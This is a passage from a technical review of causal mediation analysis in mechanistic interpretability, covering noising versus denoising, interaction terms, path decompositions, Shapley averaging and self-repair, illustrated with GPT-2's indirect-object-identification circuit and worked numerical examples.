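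The search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards one component at a time. It scores each unfinished path by changing the whole output of its earliest component, and extends the path only if the score reaches a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the unfinished path it extends. The assumption fails when two strong routes into the same component offset each other, and the search then discards both. The search also discards paths that can substitute for each other, because each scores zero when tested alone.

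With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Both figures are recall, so they don't account for anything the search included from outside that circuit. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates circuits of different sizes with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better, and can exceed 1 if they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when the circuits match the model exactly. The table gives CPR first and CMD second.

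| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Integrated-gradient edge scores | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects, removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Isolating Path Effects, counterfactual | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

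On GPT-2 small, the counterfactual version nearly matched edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, both versions did only somewhat better than random scores. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges there. A lower threshold would include more edges, but the computation required grows exponentially, and they consider the current method unsuitable for much larger models.

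The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so it doesn't test the method's main advantage. Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths that contain it, which discards the information about which edges belong to the same path. A good result shows that path scores can produce a good edge circuit, but not that the individual paths are correct.

### Dividing the effect among paths

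Other methods aim for path scores that add up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, separate the paths that meet in an MLP by writing

MLP(u + v) = MLP(u) + MLP(v) + a compensation term.

The equation is exact, but the compensation term belongs to neither path. If a component squares its input and u = v = 1, the output is 4. Each path contributes 1 and the compensation term contributes 2. Chen and colleagues leave these terms out of their paths. Removing the several hundred paths they assigned to a skill, such as induction, stopped GPT-2 small from giving its original answer in almost all cases, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This is evidence that the paths matter as a group, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes alone.

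Liu and colleagues divide the whole effect, Y(a) − Y(a′), exactly among the paths. They move the input gradually from the baseline to the clean input, multiply the gradients along each path at every step, and add up the results. In the network with Y = W·M, each path gets ½, which is the average of its pure effect of 0 and its total effect of 1. No single patching experiment on this network would produce that score. With k paths, a full account of one path's effect would take 2ᵏ⁻¹ measurements, one for every combination of a and a′ on the other paths, and their score replaces these with one number.

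The search also handles cancellation better than a simple threshold. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper limit on the scores of all the paths that could complete it, and it sets that group aside only while another candidate has a higher limit. The first k complete paths it returns are therefore guaranteed to be the k strongest by this measure. On a laptop, it could search a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths. That network was a plain stack of MLP layers, and the trained models in the study were image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so the search remains untested on language-model circuits.

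## Interaction between one component and the rest of the network

In the example with M = A and Y = A + 2M + 3AM, denoising the mediator gives an effect of 2 and noising it gives 5. The difference of 3 comes from the term 3AM, which contributes only when the input and the mediator both have their clean values. Whether to count this difference as part of the direct or the indirect effect is therefore a matter of convention. Tyler VanderWeele instead counts it separately, as an interaction.

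### The three-way decomposition

The interaction combines the same four outcomes as the other effects:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

In the example, this is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3. Adding it to the two pure effects gives VanderWeele's three-way decomposition,

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction (6 = 1 + 2 + 3).

Grouping the four terms in pairs shows how the interaction relates to the total effects:

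interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)] = total indirect − pure indirect (5 − 2)

interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))] − [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] = total direct − pure direct (4 − 1).

Each of Robins and Greenland's two-way decompositions therefore adds the interaction to one of the pure effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the first decomposition to patching in a transformer, where the mediator is a component and the rest of the input's influence travels through the bypass. The effect measured by noising equals the effect measured by denoising plus the interaction between the component and its bypass. If the interaction is positive, the component's change raises the output more when the bypass is clean, and if it is negative, the change raises the output less.

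Swapping the labels of the two prompts leaves the interaction unchanged, because the formula treats them alike. But researchers who swap the prompts usually also switch to scoring the other answer, which reverses the interaction's sign. In the example, they would report an interaction of −3. One researcher could conclude from the same four runs that the rest of the network amplifies the component, and another that the network dampens it.

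### The four-way decomposition

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition also divides the pure direct effect. Part of it is the controlled direct effect, CDE(m), with the mediator fixed at a chosen value m. The remainder is the reference interaction, which Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, write in terms of nested counterfactuals:

reference interaction = [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] − [Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)].

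This is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from m to its value under a′. VanderWeele calls the interaction defined above the mediated interaction, to distinguish it from this one. Suppose four patients all recover with the drug and not without it, and m means no aspirin. The whole effect can then fall under a different heading for each patient.

| What the patient needs to recover | When the patient takes aspirin | The total effect consists of |
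|---|---|---|
| The drug | Never | Controlled direct effect |
| The drug and aspirin | Always | Reference interaction |
| The drug and aspirin | Only when on the drug | Mediated interaction |
| Aspirin | Only when on the drug | Pure indirect effect |

The reference interaction explains why subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect can suggest an indirect effect where none exists. In the earlier case where M was always 1, the total effect was 4 and the controlled direct effect at m = 0 was 1. The remaining 3 units were all reference interaction, because the input's effect depended on the mediator's value but the input did not change that value.

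In the numerical example with M = A, the four parts are 1 + 0 + 3 + 2 if m = 0 and 4 − 3 + 3 + 2 if m = 1. Only the first two, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, depend on m. In a network, m might be zero or a mean activation, so a four-way decomposition requires choosing a baseline in addition to the two prompts. The three-way decomposition requires only the two prompts and is enough to explain why noising and denoising give different results.

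### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how the later layers combine the component's output with the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula. Let z′ be the residual stream on the counterfactual prompt, just after the component has written to it. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output from a′ to a, and δ_B the change in everything else in the stream at that point. If Ψ is the function that the rest of the network computes from the stream, the four outcomes are

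- Y(a′) = Ψ(z′)
- Y(a′, M(a)) = Ψ(z′ + δ_M)
- Y(a, M(a′)) = Ψ(z′ + δ_B)
- Y(a) = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B).

The four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram. To move between them, let g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B), where s takes the component from its a′ value at 0 to its a value at 1, and t does the same for the bypass. Then

interaction = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the total indirect effect, which moves the component along the side of the parallelogram where the bypass is clean. The second is the pure indirect effect, which moves it along the opposite side. Each bracket is the integral of the slope ∂g/∂s along its side. The difference between the slopes on the two sides is itself the integral of their rate of change as t goes from 0 to 1, so

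interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t dt ds = δ_M⊤ H̄ δ_B.

H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It measures how sharply the downstream function curves between the four runs.

The toy model Y = (X + M)² provides a check. The stream is the single number X + M, and the second derivative of its square is 2 everywhere. When X goes from 0 to 1, M goes from 0 to 2, so the interaction is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. This equals the difference between the loss of 8 and the gain of 4 found earlier.

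The formula holds for changes of any size if Ψ is smooth, as it is in GPT-2. It implies that the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram.

The interaction is zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts, or if the bypass does not change. For an MLP, the second condition is redundant, because the bypass is the MLP's input, and the MLP's activation cannot change if its input does not. The interaction is also zero if the downstream function Ψ adds the effects of the two changes, as any linear function does. Each of these conditions is sufficient even if Ψ is not smooth. If Ψ is curved, the interaction can still be zero if the curvature does not couple δ_M with δ_B, or if positive and negative curvature cancel across the parallelogram.

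Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction for six heads of the IOI circuit by gradually moving each head's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The interaction grew roughly linearly with distance, as the formula predicts when the average curvature stays about the same. It became more negative for name mover 9.9 and more positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Distance therefore affects the size of the interaction, but the sign of the interaction depends on how later layers process the change.

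### How far the two rankings disagree

Most studies use patching to rank components, so a practical test is whether the two indirect effects rank them in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each effect separately for every attention head and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
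|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The three rows fit the expectation that more similar prompts produce smaller interactions. But the correlation was 0.517 in the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, even though the counterfactual prompt only changes 1517 to 1501. A small edit to a prompt can change the activations a lot, and even a modest change in them can matter where the downstream function curves sharply.

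The result for swapped names may also come from a symmetry in the dataset. Swapping the names turns "Mary" from the right answer into the wrong one. If each pair of prompts is equally likely to appear in either order, and the score always compares the clean answer with the other name, an interaction of 3 in one order becomes −3 in the other. The average interaction is then zero for every head, even if individual pairs have large interactions. A high correlation between average effects is therefore weak evidence that the heads do not interact with their bypass on this task.

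Two rankings of heads can have a low Spearman correlation even when they agree on the most important heads. The measure gives every head equal weight, and most heads in a model have little effect on any one task, so small differences can reorder those heads without changing which heads a researcher would select. A correlation of 0.509 shows that the complete rankings differ considerably, but checking whether the important heads moved requires looking at them individually.

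Vaidyanathan and colleagues found only very small interactions in models built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. They attribute this to the compiled networks being piecewise affine, meaning that they consist of linear pieces joined together. Interactions are less likely in such networks, but they can still occur because the four runs can fall on different pieces. For example, Y = max(0, W + M − 1) has two linear pieces. If W and M both start at 0, changing either one to 1 leaves Y at 0, but changing both raises Y to 1, so the interaction is 1.

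Researchers use compiled models as benchmarks because they know the correct circuit from the program. When the interactions between components in a compiled model are small, noising and denoising measure nearly the same effect, so a method can score well without handling interactions. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would work on a trained model in which the two effects differ.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

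The IOI circuit shows which components each ranking misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual prompt. The table gives average effects on the logit difference and ranks all 144 heads from most positive to most negative.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank, pure | Rank, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
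| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
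| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary". Inserting its clean output into a run on the three-name prompt, where no other head promotes "Mary", raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing the same output from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because later heads make up most of the loss. Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but a researcher who kept the ten heads with the largest total effects would leave it out.

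Head 9.6 is a more extreme case. Its clean output raises the logit difference by 1.085 on the three-name prompt, but replacing that output on the clean prompt also raises the logit difference, by 0.473, because the rest of the network more than compensates for the loss. Head 9.6 is an established name mover, yet it ranks third from the bottom by total effect. It would rank ninth by the absolute value of that effect.

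The early and middle heads show the opposite pattern. Head 5.5 helps to signal that "John" has occurred twice, and the later heads use this signal to choose between the names in the sentence. Removing the head from the clean run lowers the outcome by 1.082, but inserting it into the three-name run has almost no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the three-name prompt contains no repeated name for the mechanism to work on. The prompt also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting a name mover's attention among "Alice", "Peter" and "Susan" cannot do much to favour "Mary" over "John". The near-zero pure effect therefore follows largely from the choice of prompts and outcome, and does not show that head 5.5 contributes little to the answer.

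The top 12 heads by total effect and the top 12 by pure effect all belong to the published circuit, but only six heads appear in both lists. The circuit has 26 heads, of which 19 are in the top 26 by total effect and 14 are in the top 26 by pure effect. The longer total-effect list omits head 9.6, four of the backup name movers and both negative name movers. The longer pure-effect list omits head 8.6, all the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, three of the four induction heads, one backup name mover and both negative name movers.

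Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by changing paths on the clean prompt, which also measures total effects, so a ranking by total effect has an advantage in reproducing their results. The score of 19 against 14 therefore does not show that the total indirect effect is the better measure in general. Both lists miss the two negative name movers only because the lists start with the most positive effects. These two heads have the lowest scores in each ranking and would be easy to find by absolute size.

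The pure effect also varied a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average. The averages are still precise because they are taken over 1,000 pairs. For example, the average for head 5.5 has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.016. But a near-zero average does not mean that the pure effect was near zero on every pair.

### What the sign can reveal

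Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret a head's role from its pure effect and interaction. A positive pure effect with a negative interaction suggests that other heads can do the same job. A pure effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests a head that matters only in the right context. A negative pure effect with a positive interaction suggests a harmful head whose influence the rest of the network partly offsets.

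These patterns fit several of the groups well. All three name movers have negative interactions, and all the induction, duplicate-token, previous-token and S-inhibition heads have positive ones. The backup name movers are less uniform. Five of the eight have negative interactions, but the interaction for 9.7 is +0.181, and those for 11.9 and 11.2 are close to zero. Removing the name movers as a group shows that the sign of the interaction does not predict which backup heads become more important.

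A head's interaction depends on its position as well as its role. The three circuit heads in layer 11 all have interactions of 0.021 or less, although one of them, 11.10, has a pure effect of −0.849. Only an MLP and the final normalisation come between these heads and the logits, so little later computation can amplify or replace their output. A small interaction may therefore reflect only a head's late position in the network.

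An interaction can have several possible causes even when its sign is clear. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which immunoglobulin and plasmapheresis each help patients with a nerve disease, but work less well together because plasmapheresis removes the immunoglobulin from the blood. This interaction is negative, as in the name movers, but it comes from one treatment interfering with the other rather than serving as its backup. The four outcomes used to calculate the interaction are the same for interference and redundancy, so a researcher has to examine what the later components do after the replacement to tell the two apart in a network.

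### Error or information

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, write that statisticians often consider interaction "a nuisance". Someone who took this view in circuit discovery would treat the pure indirect effect as the component's true contribution and the interaction as an error that noising adds to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues sometimes write in similar terms, saying that the interaction inflates or deflates the measured effect, but they reject the idea of removing it.

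The pure effect also depends on the rest of the network, which is a problem for treating the interaction as an error. The pure effect measures the component while the bypass carries a′, and the total effect measures it while the bypass carries a. These effects are opposite sides of the parallelogram. A researcher who treated the pure effect as the component's own contribution would also have to revise that contribution after relabelling the prompts.

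Discarding the interaction would also remove the largest positive total effect in the model, that of head 8.6, and leave that head with a pure effect of −0.021. Choosing more similar prompts can reduce the interaction without changing the method, but it may also hide the heads that respond to the difference between the prompts.

A compromise is to average the noising and denoising scores, which credits the component with half the interaction. In the numerical example, the mediator gets 3.5 and the direct route gets 2.5, which add up to 6. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks components by this kind of average over 71 pairs of prompts. The attention output of layer 24 ranked first, with a noising score of about 0.56. For layers 21 and 24, noising had a much larger effect than denoising, which the paper interprets to mean that these layers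 are more necessary than sufficient.

That interpretation requires both scores, because averaging removes the difference between them. A component with a pure effect of 1 and a total effect of 0 has the same average as one with a pure effect of 0 and a total effect of 1, though the first may have a substitute and the second may need a partner. In the IOI circuit, the average would be 1.43 for head 9.9 and 0.55 for head 5.5. Both heads would look important, but the averages would not show that they matter under opposite conditions.

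Ikram and VanderWeele argue that the interaction can represent a real process. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is entirely mediated interaction. Damage from a high dose of radiation does not heal and can cause infertility after the exposure has ended, so that effect is purely mediated. The distinction matters for treatment because removing the original cause would still help a patient with reflux but would come too late for the patient exposed to radiation.

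Their closest parallel to head 5.5 is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. Offspring require both her and a male. If the males are the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome, then the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, and the whole effect is interaction. Treating the interaction as an error would discard the only quantity that describes how the fish reproduce. Head 5.5 likewise needs both its own signal and the names in the clean sentence, and nearly all of its total effect is interaction.

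The IOI results support this view, but they do not show that interactions can reveal an unknown mechanism. Biologists already knew how clownfish reproduce, and Wang and colleagues had already described the IOI heads, so in both cases the interaction matched an explanation that came from other evidence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend using interactions to generate hypotheses and guide further experiments.

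Researchers also have to report the outcome metric with an interaction, because the interaction can depend on the metric. In the earlier example where a mediator and its bypass added 2 and 4 to a logit difference, the interaction was zero in logits but 0.28 in probability. Hilkens and colleagues make the same point about medical studies, where an interaction can depend on whether researchers measure effects as differences or ratios.

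Reporting both effects takes little extra compute in small models. For GPT-2 small's heads, measuring the second direction adds 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. The extra runs would show that head 9.9 is powerful but replaceable on the clean prompt and that head 5.5 depends on context, whereas a single score can make either head look unimportant.

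## Interaction among several components

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then make claims about groups of them, but the separate scores may not predict the effect of replacing the whole group. Suppose two mediators both copy the input, so M₁ = M₂ = A, with a = 1 on the clean prompt and a′ = 0 on the corrupted one. If the outcome is Y = max(M₁, M₂), it equals 1 on the clean prompt and stays at 1 after noising only one mediator. Noising both lowers it to 0, so the joint effect is 1 even though each separate effect is 0.

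If instead Y = M₁ · M₂, noising either mediator lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, and so does noising both. The separate effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is still 1.

The cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the maximum and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the product. It also equals the change in one mediator's effect when the other is set to its a′ value. That effect rises from 0 to 1 for the maximum and falls from 1 to 0 for the product.

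The two networks are the OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain why noising and denoising find different components. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. They suggest that redundant backup heads act like OR gates, and that a later head that depends on an earlier one acts like an AND gate. The AND gate comparison holds only for noising, as a simple chain shows.

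| Network | Effects of noising M₁, M₂, both | Cross-interaction | Effects of denoising M₁, M₂, both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: Y = max(M₁, M₂) | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| AND: Y = M₁ · M₂ | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| Sum: Y = M₁ + M₂ | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Chain: M₂ = M₁, Y = M₂ | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

A negative cross-interaction under noising fits both the chain and an AND gate, but denoising distinguishes them. Denoising M₁ in the chain also restores M₂, so denoising either mediator alone restores the outcome, whereas an AND gate requires denoising both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised pairs of heads in the IOI circuit, pairing an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head that supplies its signal. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this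 as serial dependence, a reading that relies on Wang and colleagues' earlier findings on the order of these heads.

The cross-interaction under noising has a different sign convention from a single component's interaction with its bypass. In the OR network, M₂ is the whole bypass of M₁, and M₁'s interaction with this bypass is −1. That interaction measures how M₁'s effect changes as the bypass goes from a′ to a, while the cross-interaction measures how it changes as M₂ goes from a to a′.

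Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify edges in GPT-2 small by running a circuit search with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. An edge that only noising finds counts as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising finds as part of an OR gate, and one that both find as part of a sum. Removing one edge of a supposed OR gate barely changed the output, while removing one edge of a supposed AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. On the IOI task, the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

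These labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some edges that belong to sums will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that the two searches are equally sensitive.

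### Decomposing a joint effect

The same accounting works for any number of components. For a set C of n components, let Y(R) be the output on the clean prompt when the components in R have their a′ values, so that Y(∅) = Y(a). Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ [Y(∅) − Y({M})] + Σ x(T).

The first sum runs over the components M in C, and each term is a total indirect effect. The second runs over every subset T of two or more components, where x(T) is the cross-interaction

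x(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

For a pair, this is Y({1}) + Y({2}) − Y({1, 2}) − Y(∅). It equals 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1 in the OR network and 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 in the AND network. The decomposition needs no assumptions about the network, because every Y(R) except Y(C) and Y(∅) cancels when all the terms are added.

With n components, there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms, of which n are single effects and 2ⁿ − n − 1 are cross-interactions. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837 cross-interactions, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Measuring only pairs of those 144 heads would take 10,296 joint replacements per prompt pair, which is feasible in a small model. But if three mediators copy the input and Y is their maximum, every single effect and pairwise cross-interaction is 0, and the whole effect is a three-way cross-interaction of +1.

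Testing components in pairs can still correct an account based on single effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small's early MLPs on the task of completing a date range with a later year. An earlier account of the circuit described these MLPs largely as a chain. Replacing MLP 1 with its average over prompts containing the year 01 lowered the outcome by 0.374, and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. In a simple chain, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, so the two MLPs seem to partly substitute for each other. MLP 0 did fit the chain, since its cross-interactions with each of the next three MLPs were negative (−0.286 to −0.391).

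### Order among several mediators

Replacing the components one after another and crediting each with the change it adds can avoid separate interaction terms, but the result depends on the order. If M₁ is replaced first, it gets 0 and M₂ gets 1 in the OR network, while M₁ gets 1 and M₂ gets 0 in the AND network. These credits swap if M₂ is replaced first. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible orders.

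Dividing an effect among paths adds further choices. For two mediators, Daniel and colleagues count 24 valid decompositions when one can affect the other, and six when neither affects the other, which leaves only three paths.

With n mediators in a causal sequence, where each can affect all the later ones, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions. Three mediators give 8 paths and 40,320 decompositions. The three IOI name movers give only six paths, because heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and cannot affect each other. A path can go through none of the name movers, any one of them, or 9.6 or 9.9 followed by 10.0. These six paths allow 720 decompositions, even if one treats everything else in the network as part of the connections.

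The order in which the network computes its components determines which component can affect which, but it doesn't determine which path a researcher should switch first. Every path is set to a in the ordinary clean run and to a′ in the ordinary counterfactual run. Neither run produces the mixed outcomes in between, so neither gives a reason to prefer one switching order over another.

Researchers can sometimes justify their choice of decomposition by their purpose. If a′ is a natural starting point and one mediator is of particular interest, they can measure the effect through that mediator with all other paths at a′. That leaves 6 of the 24 decompositions. They can also merge paths, for example by counting the path through both mediators as part of the second mediator's effect. This reduces the number of choices, but researchers still have to choose which mediator gets credit for the path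 through both.

The choice of order matters more when the interactions are stronger. In data on 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. Estimates of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and estimates of the effect through the liver enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. The evidence for interactions was weak, so any order would have led to much the same conclusion. In an OR gate, by contrast, the order determines whether a mediator is assigned all of the effect or none of it.

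### Shapley averaging

Shapley averaging uses every order in which the components could be replaced, instead of choosing one. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. A component's Shapley value is the average change from replacing it, over all orders. The values always add up to the joint effect, and two components with interchangeable roles get the same value.

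In terms of the decomposition above, the Shapley value of component i is its single effect plus an equal share of every cross-interaction it belongs to:

φᵢ = [Y(∅) − Y({i})] + Σ x(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

In the OR network, each mediator gets 0 + ½ = ½. In the AND network, each gets 1 − ½ = ½. The values are also ½ if Y = (M₁ + M₂)/2, where the mediators don't interact. A researcher who saw only these values could not tell whether removing one mediator would leave the outcome intact, eliminate it or halve it.

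Daniel and colleagues propose an average of this kind for paths. For two mediators in sequence, it gives weight ¼ to the version of a path effect with all other paths at a′, ¼ to the version with all of them at a, and 1/12 to each of the six versions in between. These are the Shapley weights for four players. With a single mediator, the average corresponds to the result of a particular randomised experiment, but Daniel and colleagues know of no similarly intuitive interpretation for two or more.

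They also recommend reporting how much the versions vary around the average. This would distinguish the additive network, where the variance is 0, from the other two, but not OR from AND, because in both the two versions are 0 and 1 and the variance is ¼. To distinguish those, one would also have to report which version is larger, and then the separate effects are more informative than their average.

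Shapley values are still useful when a method needs a single set of weights. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide an attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. Each input can carry clean or counterfactual information, so there are only eight combinations, and the three values add up to the head's total. This is a reasonable way to allocate importance, but a head multiplies queries by keys, so the two may matter only together, and their separate Shapley values would not show that.

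Gao and colleagues instead keep the interactions as separate terms. Their decomposition for two mediators has ten parts, including an interaction between the two mediators and a three-way interaction among the mediators and the input. Four parts depend on fixed reference values for the mediators. Combining these four into the pure direct effect removes the need for reference values and leaves seven parts. That is manageable for two mediators or two groups of heads, but the number of terms again doubles with each mediator or group added.

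### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long studied causes that testing one factor at a time would miss. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their standard cases to neural networks. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The breakage is overdetermined, so neither throw was necessary, but it would be strange to conclude that neither was a cause. This is an OR gate with both inputs active.

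In the second case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw preempts his, which would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Mueller considers backup heads an example of preemption, since they take over only when the main heads stop working.

Preemption is harder to detect than an ordinary OR gate. Suppose M₁ = A, Y = M₁ + M₂, and M₂ = 0.7 · A · (1 − M₁) is a backup that is active only when M₁ is off. On the clean prompt, M₁ is 1, M₂ is 0 and Y is 1. On the counterfactual prompt, all three are 0.

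| Components replaced | Effect of noising | Effect of denoising |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.3 | 1 |
| M₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Noising M₁ lowers Y by only 0.3 because the backup, M₂, supplies 0.7. Noising or denoising M₂ has no effect because its activation is the same on both prompts. Using both interventions therefore misses this backup, although it finds both inputs of an OR gate. The backup's effect of 0.7 appears only if a researcher noises M₁ first. If the compensation were complete, noising M₁ would have no effect either, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw.

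Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. That could reveal the backup in this example, but only by giving it a value that it has on neither prompt. Ablating the components already found and searching again is more direct. This works for preemption if the compensation is incomplete, because the first search can then find the main component. With overdetermination, neither component stands out, so the search has no obvious starting point.

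Varied prompts can help too. If one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, both may promote country names on a narrow set of questions. They look redundant on those questions, but prompts with only one kind of term would distinguish them.

It is uncertain how often true overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of the same output usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. But circuit searches usually discard effects below some cutoff, so they may miss two partly redundant components even though removing both together would matter. Mueller also argues that accepting a few missed components could bias research, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

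### Self-repair

Experiments on language models show that later layers often compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts that ask for a fact. For each layer, they measured how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They compared this with how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the rest of the network respond.

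The second figure was smaller than the first for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could otherwise have explained why the model learned to compensate.

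Later MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the preferred answer, also reduced the loss by lowering that logit less when the attention layer stopped raising it. Compensation can therefore come from some components lowering the answer's logit less, as well as from others raising it more.

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude from this work that compensation makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component can usually still be detected. This figure is an average, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes self-repair as too noisy to summarise easily in one number. Compensation can also exceed 100%, as it does for head 9.6 in the IOI circuit, where removing the head raises the logit difference.

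Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component. The normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing a head can shrink the stream and increase the weight of everything left in it. Suppose the stream is the vector (4, 3), where the first number measures support for the answer. Its length is 5, so the normalised support is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (1, 3) leaves (3, 0) and raises the normalised support to 3/3 = 1, even though the head itself supported the answer.

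*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found an interaction caused by normalisation in Pythia-160M. In this small model, attention and MLPs in the same layer work in parallel, so only the normalisation could respond to the removal of head 11.10, which is in the last layer. Setting the head's output to zero could raise the logit difference even when the head's direct effect was positive. A measured interaction therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a backup mechanism.

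### Testing the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in the IOI circuit by ablating the three main name movers together and then searching again. They kept eight heads whose direct effect on the logit difference after this ablation exceeded 2%, a selection they described as arbitrary. Four of the eight attend to "Mary" and copy the name, as name movers do.

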